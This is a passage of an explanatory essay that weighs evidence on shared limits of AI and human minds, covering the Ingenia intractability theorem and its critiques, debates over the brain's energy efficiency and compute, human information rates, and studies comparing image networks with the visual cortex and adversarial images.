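*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour would pass as human, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which *A* must beat that chance. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 64 of them would pass as human in any situation. Random guessing then succeeds 6.25% of the time. If situations are 100 digits long and the margin is 1/*n*², *A* passes if it succeeds 6.26% of the time.

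Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with some probability δ(*n*). Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) can be very small, but they must be non-negligible, which means each is at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d* once *n* is large enough.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues derive their theorem from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a number *k* and a supply of examples (*x*, *y*), where *x* has *n* binary digits and *y* has one. The solver also gets a promise that one of two things is true:

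- Some efficient program of size at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time.
- No program of size at most *k*, however slow, predicts *y* with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to determine which case holds. If *c* is 0.5 and *n* is 10,000, the last term is about one in 10³⁰, while 1/*n*² is one in 100 million. A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, even though the two cases look easy to tell apart, so a perfect program may exist and still be nearly impossible to find.

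Now suppose that someone had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning. That person could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the examples, with *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour, and set *K* = *k*.
2. Test the program that it returns on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best score clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

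If a perfect program exists, some run should return a program that beats chance. If one run in 100 succeeds, for instance, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. If the successful program beats chance by one percentage point, testing each run's program on a few hundred thousand fresh examples is enough to distinguish that margin from luck. If no program of size *k* can beat chance by more than that tiny term, no run can return one that does. The numbers of runs and examples grow only polynomially with *n*, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.

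Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable, a result they call the Ingenia theorem. "Intractable" means that no polynomial-time method succeeds on every case of the problem, even one allowed to make random choices and occasionally err. Small cases may still be solvable. Like Blum and Rivest's result, the theorem matters in practice only if NP-hard problems cannot be solved quickly.

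Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the proof that engineers cannot build systems that match human behaviour even approximately, because they can only use feasible methods or stop infeasible ones early. They say the systems of the next few decades will at best be "decoys" that seem human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind from parts, because feasible methods for modelling each capacity and joining the models would add up to a feasible method for the whole.

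Van Rooij and colleagues even hold that existing systems miss the theorem's very low standard, which is hard to believe of language models. A language model's replies are very often something a person would write, while a random string of 100 characters almost never is, so models seem to beat chance by an enormous margin in short written exchanges. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations become longer and more complex. But it gives no length at which systems start to fail, so it cannot show that a particular model will fail in the situations people meet.

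### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more basic fault in how *D* is used. The problem description defines *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a program can sample from in polynomial time. A method might learn well from human data but fail on the data in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case it would not help solve that puzzle.

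The original paper's appendix closes this gap by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution". But such a method would have to learn far more than human behaviour, so the theorem shows only that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy notes that this was already well known.

Guerzhoy applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If photographs and their labels replace situations and human behaviour, every step of the proof stays the same, so it would show that no feasible method can learn to label the photographs. But a network learned to do this fairly well in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which a program can do just by averaging the pixels and comparing the result with a threshold.

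A problem that is hard in the worst case can have easy cases. The driver's route problem is NP-hard, but if the towns lie along a ring road, the driver can follow the road. Some large cases with no obvious answer can be solved too. In 2006 a team proved that it had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip.

Human behaviour has plenty of structure that might help a learner. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. These regularities exclude many of the distributions that the proof allows. Van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that the distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn, although nobody has shown that it is easy.

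"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" presents Ingenia's ideal conditions as a reason to think that the real task is at least as hard as the one in the theorem. Guerzhoy answers that the theorem's task is easier than the real one in some ways but may be harder in another, because it requires success on any data distribution. Real engineers have messier data, but they only need to learn from the data that humans produce.

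### What a repaired proof would need

To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn. Guerzhoy thinks researchers could try this but would first need a precise definition of "human-like". Van Rooij and colleagues describe *D* only as what humans might do in various situations, and nobody can derive a mathematical result about human behaviour from that description alone.

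Guerzhoy doubts that it would help to look instead for one part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow step-by-step instructions, so the data could include the results of procedures designed to hide how they work, such as ciphers. But people usually need paper for long calculations, and learning may become easier if the data include what they write down. If the data leave it out, the problem may become unnatural. Nobody expects an AI to predict a message enciphered with a secret random key it has never seen, and no human could do it either.

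A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. Researchers believe that convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over an image, learn easily from photographs because their design suits them. Similarly, a learner whose design suited human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would take too long. The original theorem covers learners with any bias, but only because it requires them to work on every distribution. A repaired version would have to show that no bias helps enough to make human behaviour in particular feasible to learn.

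Van Rooij has stated the theorem more carefully elsewhere. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, reports a talk in which she and her colleagues said that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is closer to what the proof supports, since restricting the models would also restrict the behaviour they could produce. But the talk came before Guerzhoy's criticism, so it was not a reply to it. Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) repeats the criticism and mentions no repaired proof.

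The theorem still somewhat weakens the claim that human-like AI is inevitable. It suggests that knowing some efficient program produces human behaviour does not guarantee that anyone can learn that program from examples. A guarantee would need further facts about human behaviour, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-like AI to be inevitable. But engineers can succeed without a guarantee, as they did with ImageNet.

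### What the existence of brains shows

Van Rooij is also known for the tractable cognition thesis, which she set out in a 2008 paper. According to the thesis, human cognitive capacities must be feasible to compute, because people exercise them with limited time and brainpower. Psychologists can use the thesis to test theories. For example, if a theory claims that people always choose the best possible plan, but finding that plan is intractable, the theory needs revising.

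This thesis is compatible with the Ingenia theorem, because a program can be easy to run but hard to find. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for this by letting every candidate program run in polynomial time. For example, a computer that has the key to a good cipher, say 128 binary digits, can decode a message in a fraction of a second. Without the key, a computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

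Brains therefore show that human cognition is feasible to run, but they are weaker evidence that it is feasible to learn. A child comes to behave like other people within a few years, from far less language than a language model gets. But evolution has already shaped the child's brain, which may give the child a very good inductive bias, or even much of the finished program.

Evolution produced creatures with human-level language without a human brain to start from. Guerzhoy argues that if producing such creatures is intractable, then either NP-hard problems can be solved quickly after all, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. If it was an accident, we would still find ourselves in one of the rare places where it happened, but he finds the first option easier to believe.

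I think that choice is too narrow, because one success does not show how hard a problem is in general. Human minds may be one of the easier cases, as Guerzhoy's own criticism of the theorem allows. Evolution is also an imperfect comparison for Ingenia, because it had a whole planet and billions of years, and it did not copy examples of human behaviour. Its success makes it hard to argue that no physical process could feasibly produce a human-like mind, but it doesn't show that engineers can learn one from data in a few decades.

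### Finding a network and running it

The Ingenia theorem assumes that a suitable program exists, and that program could be a network. Even a sound version of the theorem would therefore limit only what engineers can find by training on human examples. If they got the weights in some other way, the finished network could still run quickly. The theorem also does not directly apply to skills that a network learns without imitating people, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go by playing against itself.

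Guerzhoy finds that critics of language models often fail to distinguish these two kinds of limit. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that machines need a world model, an internal model of how the world works. If language models lack one, it could be because no network of their kind can contain one or because they cannot learn one from text. Guerzhoy takes LeCun's argument to be about learning, since large enough networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. If so, better data or a different way of training might fix the problem without a more powerful network.

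The limit on learning applies to people too. Nobody can work out the key of a good cipher by looking at enciphered messages, and there is no reason to think a person would do better than a computer at Perfect-vs-Chance. The difficulty comes from how well the examples hide the pattern, so any learner with only those examples would face it, whether or not it resembled a brain.

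## The claim that the brain is already near the physical limits of computing

Every computer, including the brain, uses energy, takes up space and gives off heat, and physics sets a minimum for each. If brains are already close to those limits, no machine could do much more thinking than a brain does with the same energy. Networks and brains would then share a limit because of physics, not because they resemble each other.

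*Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong (Cannell, 2022), argues that brains are close to the physical limits of computing. Cannell wanted to forecast how much machines could improve after matching the brain. If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows, they could go on to improve a millionfold, perhaps quickly. If it is near the limits, they would have little room left to improve.

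### Five kinds of efficiency

Cannell assesses the brain's efficiency separately for energy, space, speed, circuits and data. He estimates that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy that a computer of its size could use.

He thinks the brain is 10 to 100 times wider than it strictly needs to be, but that a much smaller one would overheat. He calculates that a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin, assuming it loses heat only by radiating it from its surface. But blood carries heat out of a real brain, and pumped water can carry it out of a chip.

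The brain is also slow. Nerve cells fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while chips switch about a billion times a second. Cannell considers this a good trade-off, because energy use rises with switching rate. He estimates that a brain-like circuit using 10 watts at a thousand steps a second would use 10 megawatts at a billion. He thinks a large, slow memory is a better use of limited power than a small, fast one.

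Circuit efficiency is a measure of how few parts and steps a task takes. People recognise objects in a tenth of a second to a second, and each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs only a dozen to a hundred stages. Cannell infers that the brain is close to the minimum. But a brain this slow could not have used a method with thousands of stages in that time, even one that needed far less work in total.

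Cannell admits that people learn language from far fewer words than neural networks do, but he thinks networks now learn Go from about as much data as people do. He calculates that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, matched human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as he estimates a professional plays in ten years. His figure is too low because he multiplies 100,000 training updates by 4,000 positions each and gets 4 million positions instead of 400 million. At his rate of 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games, a hundred times the professional's total.

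### The least energy needed to erase a bit

The energy argument starts from a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat *Q* released at temperature *T* adds *Q*/*T* to their entropy, and therefore

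Q ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the bound is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Signals pass between nerve cells at synapses. Cannell estimates that the brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ of them and that each is active about once every two seconds, which makes 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. A brain uses about 20 watts, so each event costs

20 ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules

This is nearly 70 million times the Landauer bound, or half that if the brain uses only 10 watts, as Cannell assumes. If a synaptic event only erased one bit, the brain would be very wasteful. Cannell therefore has to show that each event does much more than that, and that no practical device could do the same work with much less energy.

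### Synapses and wiring

Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier. It multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, as a unit in an artificial network does, but it represents the result as an amount of electric charge rather than digits. It also stores the connection strength and adjusts it during learning.

Analogue precision takes a lot of energy. A count of *N* charged particles fluctuates by about √*N*, so each extra binary digit of precision takes four times as many particles. Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses need the equivalent of eight binary digits, which takes about 100,000 particles. Each particle needs about five times the Landauer energy to stand out from thermal noise, even if an appreciable error rate is acceptable. The total is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per event, or 0.16 watts for the whole brain.

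Wiring takes more energy. Cannell treats a nerve fibre or a metal wire as a row of tiny switches about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit on reliably. He calculates that moving one bit one nanometre takes 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At an average of 10 bits a second, a million kilometres of nerve fibre, roughly what a brain contains, would use 1 watt. He concludes that the brain, which uses 10 watts, could save little energy.

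The energy used by wiring is also why Cannell expects efficient AI hardware to become more like a brain. A synapse stores its connection strength where it is used, while a graphics chip keeps most connection strengths in separate memory a few centimetres away. He estimates that fetching every connection strength 100 times a second for a brain-sized network would take 300 kilowatts.

These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Cannell cites measurements of about five bits for the average synapse in one brain region, and three fewer bits would mean 64 times fewer particles. He replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy, and that a synapse needs more precision to learn than to operate because it must add up many small corrections. The wiring figure is not a general law. Ordinary Ethernet equipment sends 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 metres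 of copper, using at most 5 watts at each end. That is a twentieth of Cannell's energy per bit per nanometre, although the cable is far thicker than a nerve fibre or a wire on a chip.

In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), one commenter doubted that synapses use close to the minimum possible energy. The commenter noted that a single signal across a synapse releases thousands of molecules, that thousands of ions then flow through the cell membrane, and that the cells must use energy to pump them all back. Cannell answered that synapses need many particles for precision. The commenter replied that this did not explain why they needed so many, and the two did not settle the point.

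### Physical law or engineering

The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil made the most direct reply in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). DaemonicSigil accepts the Landauer bound but rejects the three energy requirements that Cannell adds to it.

Cannell estimates that a switch using only the Landauer energy (kT ln 2) is wrong about half the time, and that a reliable one needs about 50 times as much. DaemonicSigil answers that a computer can store a bit using the larger amount and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only the Landauer energy has to be lost as heat.

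DaemonicSigil also objects that a computer doesn't have to multiply by analogue means. Multiplying two eight-digit binary numbers digitally and then discarding them erases at most 16 bits, so the minimum energy needed is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Cannell's analogue multiplier uses about 30,000 times as much.

Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Superconducting wires, which conduct without resistance, already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

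Cannell answered in the comments that he meant conventional computers, which turn all of a bit's energy into heat whenever they erase or transmit the bit. Every commercial chip works this way, and so does the brain. A reversible computer, which recovers that energy, is possible in theory, but he expects it to be large, slow and sensitive to noise. He also notes that almost nobody is trying to build one. When another commenter called his usual wording misleading, he agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

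This concession narrows the argument, because a thermodynamic limit would apply to any machine, while Cannell's limit applies only to machines roughly like those engineers build now. It may still matter for the next decade or two of hardware. He estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of the same practical limits, so they could not improve a millionfold without a different technology.

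### More power instead of more efficiency

Even if Cannell is right about the brain's energy efficiency, a machine can use more energy than a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a company can keep adding chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle as the largest site as of November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, as much power as 52 million brains. If its chips needed a thousand times as much energy as a brain for the same work, the site could still do the work of 52,000 brains. The power figure is an estimate of capacity, not actual use, and Epoch AI says that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

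Another commenter in the prize discussion pointed out that a machine using a thousand times the brain's power would still cost less to run than a minimum-wage worker. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell largely agreed but added that energy matters a great deal for robots. His original post suggests that a human-level program might need only a kilowatt, if anyone knew how to write it.

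He does doubt that more power would make each program think faster. He estimates that a 2021 graphics chip could do arithmetic as fast as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the brain's memory. A thousand chips together could hold one brain-sized network and do enough arithmetic to run a thousand copies of it, each at about human speed. The copies would help most with work that can be divided, and together they would not be equivalent to one mind a thousand times as capable. But they would largely avoid the limit on communication between people that Griffiths describes.

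### How much computation a brain does

Comparing power use alone leaves out how much computing the brain does with its 20 watts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the brain. He gives his estimates in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations per second.

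- The mechanistic method estimates what it would take to model the brain's workings closely enough to reproduce what it can do. For example, 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second at ten operations each would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.
- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole. He gives this less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical.
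- The limit method divides the brain's power by the Landauer bound. Twenty watts can pay for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, so if each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do no more operations than that.
- The communication method uses the rate at which signals travel within the brain. He discusses it only briefly.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists do not agree on the answer, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may favour low estimates.

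The physicist David Wolpert expects the limit method to give far too high a figure. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he reasons that a nerve cell uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre and so is probably very far from the theoretical limits. Cannell criticises Carlsmith for leaving out the energy that wiring uses, and thinks the plausible range should be much narrower.

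According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre of June 2025 had the computing power of 300,000 H100s, a common AI chip that does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Counting arithmetic alone, that site could have matched 300,000 brains if matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, but not even one if it takes 10²¹. Carlsmith points out that a computer also needs enough memory, fast enough data transfer, and software that may be very hard to create. Training a network takes far more computation than running it. One image network he mentions took about a billion times as much to train as it takes to classify a picture.

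None of these methods finds the minimum computation needed for human-level thought. Simulating every molecule in a cooling cup of tea would take an enormous computer, but a simple equation predicts the tea's temperature well. A machine might likewise match human thought without modelling everything that synapses do.

### Ten bits a second

For all this computation, people produce strikingly little information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. Their main example is a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word and about one bit per character, this gives

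2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second

A character of English text carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. After "q", for example, the next letter is almost always "u". Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. The calculation therefore ignores how hard the typist hits each key, which doesn't affect the text.

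Finger speed does not seem to be the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Rates across all the tasks Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 to about 50 bits a second, so "ten" is a rough order of magnitude.

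Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, over a hundred million times the typist's output. They consider this gap unexplained. Noisy or slow nerve cells cannot explain it, because a single cell in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second on its own. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to people pursuing one train of thought at a time, while the eye processes a whole image at once. They suggest that brains first evolved to steer an animal, which can only be in one place. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people cannot think many thoughts in parallel.

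According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski agree that the estimated limit appears to hold for deliberate thought, but dispute that it applies to the unconscious control of movement, which they think occupies most of the nervous system's cells. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Zheng and Meister do consider unconscious processing, but their main example, a kitten's visual system adapting to striped surroundings, does not answer the objection about movement. The estimate is therefore best read as a limit on deliberate tasks.

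It also casts doubt on part of Cannell's case. He estimates that a person's senses take in about 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime and that synapses can store about the same amount, which he takes as a sign of good design. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorised 10 bits every second for 100 years would acquire only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than 4 gigabytes. By their figures, the brain has thousands of times more storage than it needs. They may be undercounting what people absorb without noticing, but their estimate is too far from Cannell's for his match to be good evidence of efficiency.

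Machines do not share the human limit of 10 bits a second. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters each, produces about 400 bits a second if each character counts as one bit, as it does for a typist. One data centre can also run many copies of the model at once. Zheng and Meister note that programs may play against people in tournaments of the video game StarCraft only if the organisers slow them to a human rate of action.

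### What physics bounds and what it leaves open

The Landauer bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, applies to both brains and chips. Signals in both can travel no faster than light, and both must shed heat. Near body temperature, the 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle could power at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second, 52 million times as many as a brain's 20 watts could. A reversible computer could in theory do more operations with the same power because it would erase fewer bits.

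The number of erasures a task requires depends on the method used. Cannell concedes that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks it did not evolve to do, such as multiplying large numbers. A solar-powered pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers in a fraction of a second on less than a thousandth of a watt, while most people need several minutes and a pencil, with a brain that uses 20 watts.

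## Image-recognition networks and the visual cortex

Physical limits apply to brains and chips whether or not they work alike. Vision is a better test of whether similar systems share limits, because researchers have compared image-recognition networks with the brain in detail for more than a decade. If these networks recognise objects the way people do, they might stop improving at about the human level, and the same pictures might fool both networks and people.

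### Networks that predicted monkey neurons

In people and monkeys, information from the eyes passes through a series of areas in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The inferotemporal cortex is the last area in the pathway for recognising objects. Some of its cells respond to objects such as faces or chairs, largely regardless of their size or position. Until 2014, models had only limited success at predicting how these cells respond.

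In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys as they viewed 5,760 images of animals, cars, chairs and other objects against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers ran thousands of small networks on the same images and found that the networks that sorted the objects best also tended to best predict the neurons' responses. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 across networks with random settings. It rose to 0.78 when the researchers searched for networks that were good at sorting, even though the search used no brain data.

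They then built a network that recognised the objects about as well as people did. Its last layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in the neurons' responses (the variation between images that was not noise), about twice as much as the best earlier models. It also predicted the responses better than a hypothetical model based only on each object's correct category, so the network's similarity to the cortex went beyond categorising objects correctly.

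Other researchers found similar results that year. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models with recordings from monkeys and people. Models that were better at recognising objects also tended to resemble the inferotemporal (IT) cortex more closely. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* reports that the best networks predicted activity in IT about as well as recordings from V4 did, the brain area that supplies most of IT's input. If the trend continued, engineers would produce better models of the brain just by making networks more accurate.

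A network that resembles the visual cortex can also share its weaknesses. Stanford HAI's *How Artificial Neural Networks Help Us Understand Neural Networks* (2021) describes a team that took a network known to predict the visual cortex well and gave it the images from 30 published experiments. The network predicted the performance of people with damage to the medial temporal lobe, an area best known for its role in memory. People without the damage did better than the network. Plausibly, the network does roughly what the visual cortex does and, like the patients, lacks what the medial temporal lobe adds. Healthy people don't have this limit, and engineers might remove it from a network by adding a part that does that lobe's job.

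### The turn at 70% accuracy

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) checked whether the 2014 trend had continued. They used three benchmarks, two based on monkey neurons and one on human judgements.

Brain-Score is a website where anyone can submit a network and learn how well it predicts the results of dozens of experiments on brains and behaviour. Linsley and colleagues used it as one benchmark, comparing each network's score for the inferotemporal cortex with its accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which it picks the right label out of 1,000. The best brain scores at each level of accuracy rose until accuracy reached about 70%, where the networks explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks had lower brain scores.

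The other neural benchmark used monkeys that had looked at different points of the same photographs, which let researchers map the parts of each picture that made their neurons fire. Linsley and colleagues used it to test hundreds of networks from a public library with standardised code. They also measured the networks' accuracy on a version of ImageNet that five people had taken in a year-long experiment. Of the networks, 111 (30%) scored at the human level and four scored above it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons only as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 network designed for mobile phones.

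The researchers also looked for design choices that might explain the scores. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data went with better alignment. Among the more accurate ones, nothing they examined made a difference, including the number of layers, the type of network and the amount of training data.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) explain in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the second set of recordings came from areas that respond strongly to faces in two monkeys, each of which saw 14 photographs. Such a small sample might not represent the rest of the inferotemporal cortex. But Linsley and colleagues found the same decline in three Brain-Score experiments that used different images, so the result does not depend on those 28 photographs.

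### Which parts of a picture people and networks use

The third benchmark may help explain the decline. Linsley and colleagues created an online game called ClickMe, in which players highlight the parts of a photograph that are most useful for recognising the object. They made a comparable map for a network by calculating how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's decision.

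The network whose maps were most like the players' captured about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the human maps much less closely. The researchers found that these networks relied more on clues such as background textures and labels in the picture. Such clues can work well on internet photographs, where sheep, for example, usually stand on grass.

Linsley and colleagues then trained networks to use the same parts of a picture as people. Their method, harmonisation, adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong labels:

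total error = labelling error + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map)

The number λ sets how much weight the maps get. In the 2023 paper, the team trained six networks this way with human maps for 200,000 photographs. At all three recording sites, the harmonised networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best of 135 ordinary networks. The researchers conclude that the mismatch comes mostly from the networks' training methods and data, and much less from their architecture.

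Networks kept getting more accurate as they came to resemble the cortex less, so whatever the networks of 2014 shared with the brain did not limit their accuracy. Networks could improve by using features that people ignore. They may not have needed to become less like the brain, though, because the researchers report that harmonisation aligns a network with people without reducing its accuracy.

It is less clear that the best networks have escaped a limit of human vision. ImageNet's labels include "Chesapeake Bay retriever", and many people who can see such a dog clearly could not name the breed. A network may beat people on this test only because it has been trained on more names. Five people are also too few to establish how well humans could do with enough study.

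### A plateau in a controlled comparison

The networks in these comparisons differed in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks and varying network size and the number of training images separately. They measured how well each network predicted recordings from four visual areas in monkeys, ending with the inferotemporal cortex. They also measured behavioural alignment, here meaning whether a network confused the same pairs of objects that people and monkeys do.

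Neural alignment levelled off while behavioural alignment continued to grow. With *C* as the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and 1 as the best possible score, their fitted curves are:

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

According to these curves, increasing training from 10²⁰ to 10²² operations raises neural alignment only from 0.44 to 0.46, but behavioural alignment from 0.47 to 0.60. The behavioural curve approaches a perfect score so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take roughly 10³² operations, far more than any training run so far has used. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

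Adding training images improved neural alignment more than enlarging the networks did, but training on handwritten digits hardly helped. Convolutional networks predicted the neurons' responses fairly well even before training, so part of their alignment comes from their design, which engineers partly copied from the visual system. Alignment also levelled off in networks that learned without labels.

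Both studies found that beyond some point, networks that were better at recognizing images were no better at predicting neurons' responses. Gokce and Schrimpf found that the predictions leveled off, while Linsley and colleagues found that they got worse. One possible reason is that Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks mainly on ImageNet and a similar collection, while many of the networks in the other study had also learned from much larger collections of internet images. Nobody has confirmed this, and in Linsley and colleagues' analysis, the training data did not explain the differences among the most accurate networks.

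The behavioural results also seem to conflict, since the networks' confusions became more human-like in one study while their maps became less human-like in the other. But a network can make the same mistake as a person for a different reason. For example, a person might mistake a wolf for a husky because their faces look alike, while a network might do so because both animals often appear in snow. Shared errors are therefore weaker evidence of a shared limit when researchers don't know what caused them.

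### Objections to the scores

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object to judging networks by such scores at all. They argue that a network can predict brain activity well by using features that merely correlate with the ones the brain uses. If every banana in a set of photographs is both yellow and curved, a network that responds only to yellow can predict the activity of a neuron that responds only to the curve. They want researchers to vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do in experiments on people. If the banana were green but still curved, the neuron would respond and the network would not.

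If this objection is right, neither the early rise in the scores nor the later fall is good evidence about how networks process images. The harmonised networks are a partial answer, because researchers deliberately changed which parts of a picture these networks used, and the scores went up. But the researchers still measured those scores on photographs in which many features occur together.

In 2026, Höfling and colleagues, who found that very different networks predicted human brain scans equally well, warned that larger networks may become better at predicting the brain while working less and less like it. They called for stricter tests and asked researchers to state which claims a given score can support. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks can develop human-like representations when they learn only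 very broad categories. The data included human brain scans, recordings from monkey neurons and people's judgements of which objects are similar. If the result holds up, a network does not need to tell a thousand kinds of object apart to resemble the visual system, which would help explain why better scores on that task no longer improve alignment.

### Pictures made to fool networks

Adversarial images, such as a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon, can be used to test for a shared weakness more directly. To make one, a program calculates how each pixel affects the network's confidence in a wrong label, then shifts every pixel slightly to raise that confidence. To a person, the result usually looks like the original with a little noise. Many researchers therefore took adversarial images as proof that networks and people see differently.

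Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this assumption on 38 people. They made images that fooled ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input the way the eye does so that the changes would involve details people can see. They changed each pixel by at most 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Participants saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, then saw flashing patterns that interrupt further processing, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

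As a control, the researchers added the same changes upside down. These were just as noisy, but they altered the answers of two other networks less than 1.5% of the time, while the upright changes fooled them 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright changes. When shown pictures for which neither label was right, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", people chose the targeted label more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

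The effect on people was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment, with the same number of people in each group, and estimates that the upright changes raised the error rate by four to nine percentage points. Elsayed and colleagues also found that the pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. They suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which the networks lacked, may protect people. People might also be just as vulnerable to other adversarial images that cannot be found using networks without feedback.

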